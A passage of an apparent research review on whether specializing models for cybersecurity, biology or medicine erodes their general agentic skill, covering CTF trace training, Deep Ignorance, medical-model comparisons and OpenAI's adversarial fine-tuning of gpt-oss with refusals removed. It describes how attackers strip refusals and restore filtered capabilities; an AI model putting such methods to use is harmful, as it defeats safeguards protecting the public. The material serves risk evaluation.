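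Neither project's main results include a test such as MMLU, IFEval or BFCL, so the models could have become worse at other kinds of work without the results showing it. The researchers also wrote the traces in the format of the agent software that they later used for testing, so some of the improvement may come from greater familiarity with that software. An attacker would get that part of the improvement only by using the same software.

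*Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) describes a study called PIPE that gives some support to this worry. Across 16 agent environments, models trained on traces got much worse after small changes to the interface, while models without such training remained largely stable. This account is second-hand, but Mayoral-Vilches has no obvious reason to exaggerate the weakness, since he works for Alias Robotics, which supplies security traces to customers.

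CTF-Dojo also tested the effect of supplying knowledge without training. It gave six models a write-up of each challenge as a hint, with the flag removed, whenever one was available. The average number of challenges solved rose from 168 to 217 out of 658, although only 150 challenges had write-ups. A write-up is far more specific than a textbook, so this gain is close to the most that knowledge could contribute. Putting text in a prompt does not change the weights and so cannot cause forgetting, which makes it a natural alternative to training on the same text.

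### Software agents that became worse at security

The clearest sign of lost agentic skill in this research comes from models not specialized in security. SWE-agent-LM was fine-tuned on traces of software-engineering work, such as fixing bugs. Like CTFs, this work involves reading code and running commands. Zhuo and colleagues compared SWE-agent-LM with general Qwen2.5 models of the same size, then trained both on the Cyber-Zero traces. The figures are percentages of all 323 challenges.

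| Model | Before security traces | After security traces |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 10.8 | 16.8 |
| SWE-agent-LM, 7B | 0.0 | 16.7 |
| Qwen2.5, 32B | 23.2 | 27.9 |
| SWE-agent-LM, 32B | 12.7 | 26.3 |

The smaller software agent solved none of the challenges, and the larger one solved about half as many as the general model. Zhuo and colleagues conclude that skills in debugging and writing code do not transfer to security. That would explain a lack of improvement, but not a large decline. When they read the smaller model's attempts, they also found that it was failing to follow basic instructions, which better explains the drop. It had apparently overfitted to one kind of task so severely that it could no longer carry out another.

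The strength of this evidence depends on which general models were tested. SWE-agent-LM was fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-Coder-Instruct. Cyber-Zero labels the general models Qwen2.5-Instruct, but CTF-Dojo lists identical scores under the name Qwen2.5-Coder-Instruct. If CTF-Dojo's label is correct, the table compares SWE-agent-LM with its own original model, and the drop from 10.8% to zero is a loss caused by fine-tuning. If Cyber-Zero's label is correct, the models are only related, though a gap this large would still be hard to explain by the difference between the two Qwen models.

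After training on security traces, the software agents nearly caught up with the general models, so their earlier specialization had done little lasting harm to their ability to learn CTFs. However, training on 9,464 traces could have either restored a suppressed skill or taught it again, and the experiment can't show which.

SWE-agent-LM and the tool-use model that Diao and colleagues trained both show that training on agentic data doesn't always prevent forgetting. A model trained on Cyber-Zero might do just as badly at fixing bugs or planning an experiment.

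### The missing comparison

The models trained on text are hard to compare with those trained on traces because the two groups had different tests and different base models. Cisco and Trend Micro, which trained on text, started from Llama and mostly measured knowledge and general abilities. The trace projects started from Qwen and counted captured flags. The evidence therefore doesn't quite show that training on text adds knowledge but reduces skill, while training on traces adds skill.

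The fall in Primus-Base's IFEval score makes a loss of agentic skill likely, but a limited search found no published study that tested a model on the same agentic security tasks before and after training it on cybersecurity text.

The closest evidence is a small comparison that k3-sec-8b's developer published on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. It compared k3-sec-8b, which was trained on traces, with Foundation-Sec-1.1-8B-Instruct, a later version of Cisco's text-trained assistant. The Cisco model answered all 45 knowledge questions correctly but completed only 8 of 30 agentic trials, while k3-sec-8b answered 43 questions correctly and completed 15 trials.

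This result cannot show forgetting, although it looks like the expected pattern, because the two models have different origins. The k3-sec model comes from Qwen3-8B and the Cisco model from Llama 3.1-8B, and that difference could account for the whole gap. In a separate run of the same tasks, plain Qwen3-8B completed 24 of 30 trials with no security training. The 30 trials were also only ten tasks repeated three times. The k3-sec model did better on six tasks and the Cisco model on one, and a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about one time in eight. The developer had also chosen new training data for k3-sec by studying its failures on these same tasks.

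The developer's comparisons with Qwen3-8B are more relevant because it is k3-sec's base model. The first three versions, trained on 135 to 157 traces, completed 40% to 60% of the trials, compared with 80% for Qwen3-8B. Version 6 completed 90% in the direct comparison, but the developer's version history lists 70%, and the test software changed during the project. On a general knowledge test of 60 MMLU questions, k3-sec answered 32 correctly and Qwen3-8B answered 33, but a test this small could easily miss a real drop of ten points.

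The page also lists a score for RedSage-Qwen3-8B-taught, which completed 16 of 30 trials, eight fewer than plain Qwen3-8B. Its name suggests that the two models share an origin, in which case this could be a version of the missing comparison, but the developer does not explain how it was trained.

The Primus models would allow a much better test at little cost, because Trend Micro has released their weights and the original model is also public. An evaluator could run the original, Primus-Base and Primus-Merged with the same agent software to see whether Primus-Base, which loses instruction following, also solves fewer challenges, and whether Primus-Merged recovers them. A model that solves 5% of Cybench solves only two challenges, so even a severe loss would change the count by just one or two. Models of this size can solve more of the easier InterCode-CTF challenges, so a decline would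 be easier to detect there.

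## Evidence from models specialized in biology, chemistry and medicine

Most of the evidence on models specialized in biology and chemistry comes from written questions, because complete tasks require laboratory work. Medical models are a useful stand-in because they learn from much the same scientific literature as a biology model would, and researchers can often compare them with the public models they were fine-tuned from.

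### Deep Ignorance

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether dangerous biology is harder to teach to a model that never saw the relevant papers in pretraining. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data with text related to biological threats removed. They then attacked the models by training them further on about 24,000 biology papers, for up to 10,000 steps and roughly 300 million tokens. None of the ten earlier studies they list had gone beyond 3,000 steps. The filtered models resisted the attack well, and their scores on WMDP-Bio, the biology part of WMDP, stayed low.

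The experiment is weaker evidence about forgetting than its size suggests. The team measured general ability with MMLU, PIQA (everyday physical reasoning), HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) and LAMBADA (guessing the last word of a passage), but it reports those scores only from before the biology attack. The abstract's phrase "no observed degradation to unrelated capabilities" describes the effect of filtering, so it is not evidence that 300 million tokens of biology text did no harm.

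These tests also would not have detected a loss of agentic skill, since none of them involves planning or tool use. The models had little agentic skill to begin with. O'Brien and colleagues skipped formal instruction training because answering single questions does not require a model to act as a chatbot or an agent.

The team also tried mixing general encyclopedia text into the biology papers. This did not make the attack more effective, but the team judged the attack by biology scores, so the mixture could have protected general skills without the team noticing.

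A side experiment does give scores before and after training, though the training had nothing to do with biology. It tested whether filtered models did badly on WMDP-Bio only because they had seen too few multiple-choice questions. The team trained an unfiltered and a filtered model on almost 99,000 documents of multiple-choice practice from MMLU's training set, after removing any that might teach biology research. The scores are percentages, and the WMDP-Bio row covers 868 questions whose answers are hard to guess.

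| Test | Unfiltered: before | After | Filtered: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio | 43.6 | 45.6 | 33.9 | 35.8 |
| MMLU | 45.7 | 43.6 | 44.7 | 41.6 |
| PIQA | 76.6 | 75.7 | 76.7 | 76.2 |
| LAMBADA | 51.9 | 61.6 | 54.1 | 61.7 |
| HellaSwag | 55.2 | 55.7 | 55.8 | 55.7 |

MMLU scores fell by two to three points even though the practice material came from MMLU's own training set. LAMBADA scores rose enough to raise the average of the four general tests by 1.8 points for the unfiltered model and 1.0 for the filtered one. An evaluator who reported only that average would have described a loss of general knowledge as a small gain in general ability.

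The rise on WMDP-Bio amounts to 17 or 18 questions per model, which could be due to chance or practice with the format. Gains on this test may not reflect more knowledge of biology, because a model can answer some questions from the options alone. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the full WMDP-Bio, compared with 25% for random guessing. Three language models that saw only the answer options all got the same 405 of the 1,273 questions right. The team removed those questions to make the harder set.

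O'Brien and colleagues also tried to teach the filtered models false biology. They had a language model rewrite the papers to be full of errors, then trained the models on the rewritten papers, but the models' biology scores often rose. The team suspects that the text made the models more attuned to biological concepts and so better at exploiting shortcuts in the test. If training on false papers can raise a score, then a gain after training on real papers is weak evidence of new knowledge. A specialized model may have lost general skill and gained less biology than its score suggests.

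An attacker may not need to put the knowledge into the weights. The filtered models did well on biology questions when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Like the write-ups in CTF-Dojo's prompts, such a passage doesn't change the weights. Supplying the passage may not add much danger, though, because someone who can search for the right document could read it without the model's help, as O'Brien and colleagues point out.

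### Medical models and their originals

Developers of medical models have often claimed large gains from continued pretraining on medical papers. Jeong, Mani and colleagues (2024), in *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, checked those claims for ten language models from seven families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For three of the families, the developers had published no comparison with the original model, and none had tested whether the gains were statistically significant.

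Jeong and colleagues compared each medical model with its original on exam-style questions about medical knowledge and on questions about clinical notes, the often messy documents that doctors write about their patients. To decide whether a difference in accuracy was real, they drew 10,000 random samples from the test questions, allowing repeats, and calculated the difference for each sample. They counted a win or a loss only if the middle 95% of those differences were all above zero or all below it.

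The table gives the percentage of comparisons with each outcome. "Letters only" means the researchers restricted the model's answer to the option letters and took the most probable one. In the fine-tuned rows, they first trained both models on practice questions for the relevant test.

| Questions and conditions | Medical model better | No clear difference | Original better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam, no worked examples | 9.0 | 56.2 | 34.8 |
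| Exam, three worked examples | 12.4 | 49.4 | 38.2 |
| Exam, no worked examples, letters only | 16.9 | 68.5 | 14.6 |
| Exam, both models fine-tuned | 53.8 | 46.2 | 0.0 |
| Notes, no worked examples | 28.0 | 36.0 | 36.0 |
| Notes, three worked examples | 26.7 | 16.7 | 56.7 |
| Notes, no worked examples, letters only | 34.7 | 37.3 | 28.0 |
| Notes, both models fine-tuned | 6.7 | 90.7 | 2.7 |

The first row covers 89 comparisons, of which the medical models won 8 and lost 31. If medical training had made no difference, chance would have produced about two of each, so the losses are real, at least under these conditions. The most striking figure, the 56.7% loss rate on clinical notes, comes from only 30 comparisons, because most of the notes were too long to fit in a prompt with worked examples.

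*Biomedical Large Languages Models Seem not to be Superior to Generalist Models* (Dorfner, Dada and colleagues, 2024) reached a similar conclusion using medical data that the models had not seen.

### How the prompt and the statistics changed the result

Jeong and colleagues chose a prompt separately for each model. For tests with worked examples, they tried up to 110 combinations of prompt format and examples and kept the one that did best on a separate set of questions. They then repeated the analysis less carefully, choosing the prompt that suited the medical model, giving the same prompt to the original model, and counting any difference in accuracy as a win. The medical models' win rate rose from 9.0% to 74.2% on exam questions without worked examples, and from 28.0% to 60.0% on clinical notes.

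The choice of prompt can change results a great deal even when the statistics are sound. With three worked examples in the prompt, the medical model Clinical-Camel-70B won none of its exam comparisons and lost 36.4% of them. When both models used the prompt that suited Clinical-Camel, it won 54.5% and lost none. On one of those tests, apart from the choice of worked examples, the best prompts for the two models differed mainly in the punctuation around the words "Question" and "Answer".

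An evaluator who fine-tunes a model to imitate an attacker can easily make the same mistake. Spending weeks finding prompts for the specialized model, then running the original once with those prompts as a baseline, would exaggerate the gain from specialization. Reusing prompts developed for the original model would exaggerate the loss.

### Lost medicine or lost manners?

Much of the apparent damage to these medical models seems to come from answers in a form the grader could not accept. Restricting their answers to the option letters reduced their loss rate on exam questions from 34.8% to 14.6%, although Clinical-Camel-70B and OpenBioLLM-70B did worse.

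The clearest case is BioMedGPT-LM-7B, whose developers trained Llama-2-7B-Chat, an instruction-following model, on medical papers. Without worked examples in the prompt, it did worse than the original on 11 of 13 exam-style tests. On clinical notes it often refused to answer or produced irrelevant text, much as Primus-Base tended to continue the user's text after training on security documents. Yet when Jeong and colleagues fine-tuned both models on practice questions, BioMedGPT beat the original on three of the four tests they could use. It had learned some medicine, but it had become so much worse at answering prompts that its earlier results did not reflect that knowledge.

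This result matters to an evaluator because the original model had the same fine-tuning and still scored lower than the model trained on medical papers. Across all the models, though, the medical versions' advantage on exam questions averaged only 1.6 percentage points. On clinical notes, the two models mostly tied after fine-tuning, so the training on medical papers seems to have helped little there.

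Apparent gains can also come from the answer format. Without worked examples, Clinical-Camel-70B and Med42-v1-70B beat their base model, Llama-2-70B, in most comparisons on clinical notes. Llama-2-70B had not been trained to follow instructions, while the medical training data for both models included conversations. Jeong and colleagues caution that the gains may therefore be overestimated. When three worked examples showed the base model what to do, Clinical-Camel lost two of its three comparisons and won none, though Med42-v1 kept its advantage.

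In *M-QALM* (2024), fine-tuning Llama 2 on medical multiple-choice questions improved its scores on multiple-choice tests it had not been trained on. Similar questions in the training data could explain only about 60% of the improvement. Fine-tuning on written answers mostly taught the model the expected form of an answer.

These results are good evidence that further training on medical text can make a model worse at answering medical questions. But the models are old and most of the developers used simple methods, so the results are a poor guide to how much skill a model would lose if a careful developer trained it this way today.

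### Newer medical models

*MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) describes medical versions of Google's Gemma 3 models. The 4-billion-parameter version scored 13.7 points higher than the original on MedQA, a medical licensing exam, and 10.2 points higher on MMLU's virology questions. Its college biology score fell from 77.8% to 70.8%, a difference of about ten questions that could be due to chance. The 27-billion-parameter version also did much better than its original on MedQA, but Google gave it extra computation when answering, so the gain cannot be attributed to training alone.

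Google also tested the models as agents in AgentClinic, where the model plays a doctor who questions a simulated patient, orders examinations, interprets the results and gives a diagnosis. Over 415 text-only cases, the larger MedGemma did better than Gemma 3 27B, so specialization helped on this multi-step task. But the test favours a medical model, because medical knowledge helps at almost every step and 215 of the cases came from MedQA, the exam on which MedGemma had improved so much.

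The smaller MedGemma and the model it was fine-tuned from both had trouble following AgentClinic's instructions. The original model had so little agentic skill that an evaluator cannot learn much from this comparison about whether fine-tuning reduced it. The same is true of the base models in cybersecurity and in *Deep Ignorance*.

*KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), from the Korean company NAVER, describes a more elaborate training method. The team started with Gemma-4-31B-IT and trained a separate specialist for each kind of medical task, such as answering exam questions or handling consultations. It then trained a single model on text that model had written itself, to combine the specialists' skills. On HealthBench Hard, which grades replies to health queries against lists of criteria, the score rose from 22.95 to 41.87 when the model answered directly, and from 23.80 to 51.48 when it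 reasoned in writing first. The team did not adjust these scores for length, so some of the gain may come from longer replies, which have more chances to meet the criteria.

The replies improved without a loss of medical knowledge, since accuracy on four multiple-choice medical tests stayed level or rose slightly. The same recipe also improved a second model, Qwen3.8-27B, on HealthBench. But these are all medical tests, and a model can do well on them while getting worse at following instructions, as happened to the medical model that Diao and colleagues trained.

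Training a model for one medical skill can damage another, a problem NAVER's team set out to solve. Its report describes an earlier project, ConRub-Med, that used reinforcement learning to improve Qwen3-32B's replies to health queries. The model's HealthBench Hard score rose from 9.46 to 33.17, but its score on MedXpertQA, a difficult knowledge test, fell from 22.41 to 17.55. NAVER's team saw a similar trade-off when it trained Gemma on consultations, even after mixing in multiple-choice medical questions. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a model specialized in biology has improved at every biological task. ConRub-Med also shows that reinforcement learning does not always preserve a model's existing abilities, although it performed well in this respect in the experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues.

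### Chemistry and the shortage of whole tasks

In experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues, supervised fine-tuning on chemistry questions weakened a model's older skills much more than reinforcement learning did. But none of the tests of general skills was a long task, so the result does not show how chemistry training would affect an agent planning a synthesis or interpreting a failed reaction.

Biology evaluations have the same limitation. WMDP-Bio doesn't test tool use or image interpretation, which O'Brien and colleagues note real misuse may require. Some written tests are closer to laboratory work. Wallace and colleagues cite BioLP-bench, which tests understanding of laboratory protocols, and LAB-Bench, which covers skills used in biology research. But finding a mistake in a protocol doesn't show that a model could manage a two-week experiment.

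Some multi-step tasks in nearby fields are safe to run. *GRASP* (2026), a study of agents that improve themselves, uses three clinical benchmarks. In MedAgentBench, the agent searches a live server of patient records, reconciles medication orders and writes new entries, which must match the expected result. A second version adds longer decisions and safety rules, while FHIR-AgentBench tests agents on clinical questions and tool use in a separate records system. In BixBench, a biology benchmark that the research organisation FutureHouse helped create in 2025, agents analyse real datasets entirely on a computer.

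It is unclear whether anyone has tested a specialized biology model and the model it was built from on an agent benchmark. Even in medicine, agent tests tend to use general-purpose models. *MedBench v4* (2025), a Chinese medical benchmark, tests MedGemma on images and text, but the agents it describes run on general models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet. It also compares MedGemma with the strongest general models, not with the model Google started from, so it cannot show the effect of medical training.

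MedGemma 27B and Gemma 3 27B would be a good pair to test on MedAgentBench. Both have public weights, and the benchmark's tasks depend less on medical knowledge than diagnosis does, so a loss of tool-use skill would be easier to detect. The result would apply only partly to laboratory biology, because a records server can reject a bad request immediately, while a failed experiment may go unnoticed for days and give little indication of which step went wrong.

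## Evidence from malicious fine-tuning of open-weight models

Developers built most of the specialized models described so far to be better security or medical assistants. In August 2025, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI instead specialized a model to find out how dangerous an attacker could make it. They trained one version of gpt-oss-120b for biology and another for cybersecurity before OpenAI released the weights. The model has 117 billion parameters, and OpenAI had already trained it extensively to use tools and work as an agent, so it had more agentic skill to lose than many of the smaller models in earlier research.

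### The assumed attacker

Wallace and colleagues imagine an attacker with technical expertise, good reinforcement learning infrastructure, the ability to collect data on dangerous subjects, and a seven-figure computing budget (USD). This attacker can't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but can do a lot of extra training on an existing one. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* also predicts that misuse of the largest open models will come mainly from well-resourced actors, because running and fine-tuning these models takes a lot of hardware and skill.

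The team mostly used RL, with the training system OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models. It also reported results throughout for an anti-refusal version of gpt-oss with no domain training, which is the fair baseline for measuring gains in ability.

The researchers compared their models with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High" capability under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. In biology, a High model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. The researchers did not fine-tune the other open-weight models or give them the same tools, and they acknowledge that they therefore underestimated what an attacker could do with those models.

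### Biology: better answers, mostly from compliance and browsing

OpenAI used RL to train the biology version to alternate between reasoning and browsing the web. The training data included public biology questions, material OpenAI had developed with experts, and browsing tasks. The team added exercises in finding errors in laboratory protocols because, in early experiments, the model trailed human experts most on this task.

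After fine-tuning, the model scored substantially higher on many of the biology tests. It scored one point above o3 on a test of tacit knowledge (practical know-how that people rarely write down) and below o3 on the other three internal tests. It was still worse than human experts at finding faults in protocols, despite the extra training. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four more tests. The model did about as well as o3 on these on average, and about three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with browsing.

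Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to anti-refusal training and the browsing tool, which leaves a smaller share for the biology data. A browser supplies facts that the model would otherwise have to store in its weights, as do the write-ups that CTF-Dojo's researchers put in their prompts. The experiment is therefore a weak test of how absorbing a large amount of new biology affects a model.

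Wallace and colleagues did not try continued pretraining on biology papers. That would have been a harder test, because it would include no practice in browsing or calling tools and so would carry more risk of forgetting than the method they used. OpenAI had filtered hazardous text out of gpt-oss's pretraining data and roughly halved the share of several biology datasets. The model still did about as well on biology questions as o4-mini, a closed model that OpenAI had trained without halving those datasets. This suggests that an attacker would gain little by putting the material back, but Wallace and colleagues list further pretraining on the removed documents as one way their study may have underestimated an attacker.

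The eight biology tests all consist of questions, although the model could browse while answering the internal ones. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that SecureBio also tried the fine-tuned model on some agent-based tasks. Across its whole assessment, SecureBio found the model generally better than DeepSeek R1 but less reliable than o3. The model card gives no separate scores for the agent-based tasks and does not compare the fine-tuned model with the original on them, so it is unclear from these tasks whether biology training changed the model's agentic skill.

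### Cybersecurity: little change

For cybersecurity, the team used RL on 264 capture-the-flag challenges. The model worked in a terminal with security tools installed and could browse the web, except for sites that contained solutions. The team used Cybench to decide when to stop training and kept professional-level challenges for the final test. They also tested the model on five cyber ranges.

The score on professional challenges rose slightly but stayed within the confidence interval of the original model's score. On the cyber ranges, every model scored 0% without hints. Wallace and colleagues imply that models had some success with hints, while OpenAI's model card states that no model solved any scenario even with them.

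This gain is small compared with those Qwen3 models made after training on CTF-Dojo's traces. Wallace and colleagues suggest that gpt-oss had less to gain because OpenAI had already trained it extensively as an agent. In biology, the improvement came mainly from removing refusals and from browsing, but the original model never refused the cyber tasks, and browsing rarely helped with them. According to an automated classifier, the fine-tuned model did not try to browse 74% of the time, and browsing found information that helped it make progress only 4% of the time.

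The team also tried supervised fine-tuning on successful attempts by an internal predecessor of o3. In a second variant, gpt-oss first reworded each message so that the training text would be closer to its own writing. Neither variant improved the model's performance, though the second should have done better if off-policy text had been the problem. The examples may have taught gpt-oss nothing useful, or they may have taught it something while weakening other skills. The researchers do not report the general test scores that would help distinguish these explanations.

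Letting the model propose several actions at each step and choose the best one also helped little. None of these additional methods improved results by more than four percentage points.

Retries did raise the score, but slowly. The researchers fitted the curve

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α),

where pass@k is the share of challenges solved at least once in k attempts, p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and α reflects how similar the attempts are. If they are independent, α is 1. If they tend to fail in the same way, α is smaller and each retry adds less. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. That many would probably be practical only where failures go unnoticed, as in a search of public code for weaknesses.

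### General failures without evidence of a general loss

Most of the cyber failures Wallace and colleagues observed came from weak general agentic skill, not from a lack of cybersecurity knowledge. The model misunderstood the time limits on its tools, waited for slow commands, or gave up early and guessed the answer. It sometimes had parsing problems when using tools, and it abandoned promising approaches too soon. On the cyber ranges, it underused the hints.

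This is good evidence that general skill limits performance on end-to-end tasks. The neglected hints are especially strong evidence because they gave the model a rough plan for reaching its goal, so its failure can't be explained only by not knowing what to do.

The evidence would be stronger if the researchers had reported how often each kind of failure occurred. It can also be hard to tell from reading an attempt whether the agent failed because of a general weakness or a gap in knowledge. An agent that does not know the right technique may start trying every possibility, run out of time and guess. A reader could reasonably classify that as poor time management, even though the agent would have finished quickly if it had known the technique.

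None of this shows that fine-tuning caused the failures, because the researchers do not compare how well the original and fine-tuned models manage their time or use their tools. The scores give no sign of a loss either. The fine-tuned model did slightly better on the professional challenges, and the original model already failed every cyber range. It seems more likely that gpt-oss had these weaknesses before fine-tuning and that training on 264 challenges did not fix them.

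A modest loss could still have gone unnoticed, partly because OpenAI reports pass@12, which counts a challenge as solved if at least one of 12 attempts succeeds. If fine-tuning lowered the chance of solving a challenge in one attempt from 40% to 30%, the chance of at least one success in 12 independent attempts would fall only from 99.8% to 98.6%. The same relative loss is easier to see on a hard challenge. If the chance per attempt fell from 2% to 1.5%, pass@12 would fall from about 22% to 17%. But with confidence intervals several points wide, even that drop could look like noise.

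The choice of when to stop training may also have hidden some damage to the model's skills. The team used a validation set, the agentic tasks in Cybench, to decide when to stop, so it kept a version of the model that did well on them. If longer training had begun to damage planning or tool use, the team would probably have discarded the damaged versions, as a competent attacker would. The final model is therefore not evidence of what happens when someone trains for too long.

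The cyber ranges could hardly have revealed a loss, because the score was already zero before fine-tuning. OpenAI ran 30 trials of each evaluation, and a model with a true success rate of up to about 10% could plausibly fail all 30. Fine-tuning could therefore have halved a success rate in that range without changing the reported score.

### What OpenAI measured and what it asserted

The study's statements about how well the model kept its abilities are not all based on the same kind of evidence.

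| Claim | Version of the model | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals fell to nearly 0% | Anti-refusal | Measured |
| Performance held up on benchmarks such as GPQA | Anti-refusal | Reported for question-answering tests |
| Biology answers improved | Biology | Measured on question sets |
| Professional CTF performance rose slightly | Cyber | Measured, but within the confidence interval |
| Most cyber failures were general ones | Cyber | The researchers' reading of attempts, without counts |
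| Training largely preserved reasoning | All fine-tuned versions | Asserted |

Wallace and colleagues write that their training process changes refusals and improves capabilities "while largely preserving the model's reasoning capability", which is the claim that matters most for lost skill. OpenAI's model card says, without the qualifier "largely", that the training system preserves the model's "reasoning behavior". Neither document supports the claim with a general reasoning score for the biology or cyber version.

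The claim is plausible. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss with RL on a broad range of tasks, and the researchers did not expect a little more RL to change its general capabilities dramatically. The model also practised using tools throughout the domain training, and it learned from its own attempts, which may cause less forgetting. But the claim rests on an expectation rather than a measurement, and RL does not always protect existing skills, as the drop in ConRub-Med's knowledge score showed.

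The GPQA result can't fill this gap because it is for the anti-refusal version. It would also be hard to repeat the test fairly on the biology version, which was trained on GPQA's biology questions and WMDP's biology and chemistry questions. A high score on those questions could result from that training.

OpenAI reports that the released gpt-oss-120b, at its highest reasoning setting, scored 62.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, and 67.8% on the retail part of Tau-Bench, in which an agent helps simulated customers by calling tools. OpenAI also tested the released and anti-refusal versions on software-engineering and research tasks. Neither document gives a score for the biology or cyber version on any of these tests of general agentic skill.

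OpenAI could have made the missing comparison fairly easily, since it already had the tests and the models. It ran 477 of the SWE-bench Verified tasks for one of its risk evaluations, enough that a drop of six or seven points would be hard to attribute to chance. Running them on the biology version would have been particularly informative. That version's training included browsing but no software work, so any drop would show how far the side effects had spread.

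### METR's review

Before the release, OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its methods. In October 2025, METR published an account of its part in the review. METR had worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI reviewed and approved the account before publication.

METR made 17 recommendations and classed six as high-urgency. OpenAI says it adopted nine, although the figures in METR's table add up to eight. Across all reviewers, OpenAI received 22 recommendations and acted on 11.

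METR describes only its six high-urgency recommendations in detail, and none concerns whether the model kept its general skills. METR asks for checks on ProtocolQA (a test of finding errors in laboratory protocols), training data closer to that test, results with more computation per question, a clearer description of the assumed attacker, refusal rates before and after fine-tuning, and clear criteria for calling a model High. The request about refusals comes closest to addressing general skills, because METR wanted OpenAI to specify which failures came from refusing and which from a lack of capability. Even so, that would not show whether the model never had the capability or lost it during training.

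METR gives only the categories of the other 11 recommendations, so they may have raised the issue. OpenAI's summary of the reviewers' advice covers the recommendations it adopted and three urgent ones it declined. It does not mention a test of general skill either.

Such a test would have fitted the review's terms, since OpenAI accepted proposals for better elicitation of dangerous capabilities or additional evaluations if they were relevant to catastrophic risk and feasible within 14 business days. If training had weakened the model's planning, OpenAI would have failed to elicit its full capability, which the reviewers were trying to prevent. The reviewers may have seen no sign of a problem in the attempts they read. However, the results and transcripts that METR received at the start came from a fine-tuned version of o4-mini, and OpenAI ran the gpt-oss experiments after getting the reviewers'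 advice.

METR was satisfied with OpenAI's response to five of its six urgent recommendations. METR still objected that the company had not published clear criteria for deciding when a model reaches High capability. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry, but it did not share them.

The review also left out attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed, and companies that might accidentally increase a model's dangerous abilities. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that does major retraining and then publishes the new weights for others to build on. Retraining on that scale is more likely than OpenAI's short RL run to teach a model new biology and to damage its other skills, so the study's results may not apply to that case.

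### Later releases and tests

OpenAI released gpt-oss partly because of these results. In the version of their study for the ICLR 2026 conference, Wallace and colleagues conclude that the release causes only limited new harm. They had hoped other developers would use their approach. However, a limited search found no later study that trained a general-purpose open model for a dangerous field in this way and reported its general agentic skill before and after.

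Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel write in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models of similar capability within weeks of gpt-oss without presenting comparable evaluations. They also report that people have published hundreds of versions of gpt-oss with the refusals removed. Researchers could compare some of these with the original on tool calling and long tasks. This would show how much agentic skill remains when people without OpenAI's training system remove refusals, but it would not show the effect of domain training.

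Wei, Siegel and Henderson (2025) later did fine-tune an open biological model as an attacker might. *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* describes their tests of Evo 2, which was trained on genetic sequences instead of ordinary text. Its developers had left data on certain viruses out of its training. Fine-tuning for less than an hour on one processor restored abilities that this filtering was meant to prevent. The study is useful evidence about how long such safeguards last, but not about the loss of agentic skill, because Evo 2 could not plan or use tools to begin with.

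In July 2026, the British government institute UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, published a joint preliminary assessment of the cyber capabilities of a newer model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). Moonshot had made the model available but was still planning to release the weights, so the institutes presumably tested it without fine-tuning it.

NVIDIA lists scores on several biology and chemistry tests for Muse Glimmer, an open-weight model that Meta released in August 2026. The model scored 86.5% on WMDP-Bio, slightly ahead of Gemma4-31B and Qwen3.6-27B, but 41.5% on SecureBio's test of molecular biology methods, behind both. Since the two tests rank the models differently, neither is likely to reliably predict how they would perform as agents. None of the listed biology and chemistry scores are for an adversarially fine-tuned version, so they also can't show what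 training in those subjects would add or damage.

In October 2026, Meta released Muse Spark Open, an 816-billion-parameter model for complex coding and autonomous work. According to Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China's AI dominance* (2026), Meta gave the model extra safety training because others can modify open weights, and said the model had met its criteria for release. Mint does not report whether Meta tested those safeguards by fine-tuning the model as an attacker would.

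## Ways to keep general skill during and after specialization

A company building a security assistant and an attacker both want a model that knows the field and can still plan and call tools. Either can protect these general skills during training, restore them afterwards, or run the original model alongside the specialized one.

### Mixing general data into the training

Data mixing adds general examples to the domain data so that training keeps exercising older skills. If α is the share of general examples, the trainer minimizes

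L = (1 − α) × L_domain + α × L_general,

and each step becomes

θ_new = θ − η × ((1 − α) × g_domain + α × g_general).

Ordinary domain fine-tuning lacks the second gradient, g_general, which corrects for drift away from the model's older skills. This gradient is nearly zero at the start and grows as the model drifts. Training settles where the two gradient terms cancel. A larger α moves that point closer to the original model and further from the weights that best fit the domain data.

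A larger α also makes training longer, because showing the model the same amount of domain text takes 1/(1 − α) times as long. That is 1% longer when α is 0.01 and 43% longer when it is 0.3. Mixing can be relied on to protect only the skills that the general examples exercise, so conversations about cooking may not preserve a model's ability to read error messages.

*On-Policy Distillation* (October 2025) describes how Thinking Machines, a company that offers a model-training service, tried to build an assistant that knew its internal documents. It trained Qwen3-8B, which could not have seen the documents before, on different mixtures of documents and general chat examples. The company did not have Qwen3's pretraining data, so it created the chat examples by taking prompts from Tulu 3, a public instruction dataset, and having Qwen3-8B answer them. It measured new knowledge with questions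 about the documents and instruction following with IFEval.

| Qwen3-8B | Internal knowledge | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 18% | 85% |
| After training on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| After training on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The 70% model after on-policy distillation | 41% | 83% |

Training on documents alone raised knowledge by 25 points and lowered instruction following by 40 points. With 30% chat data, knowledge rose by 18 points and instruction following fell by only 6.

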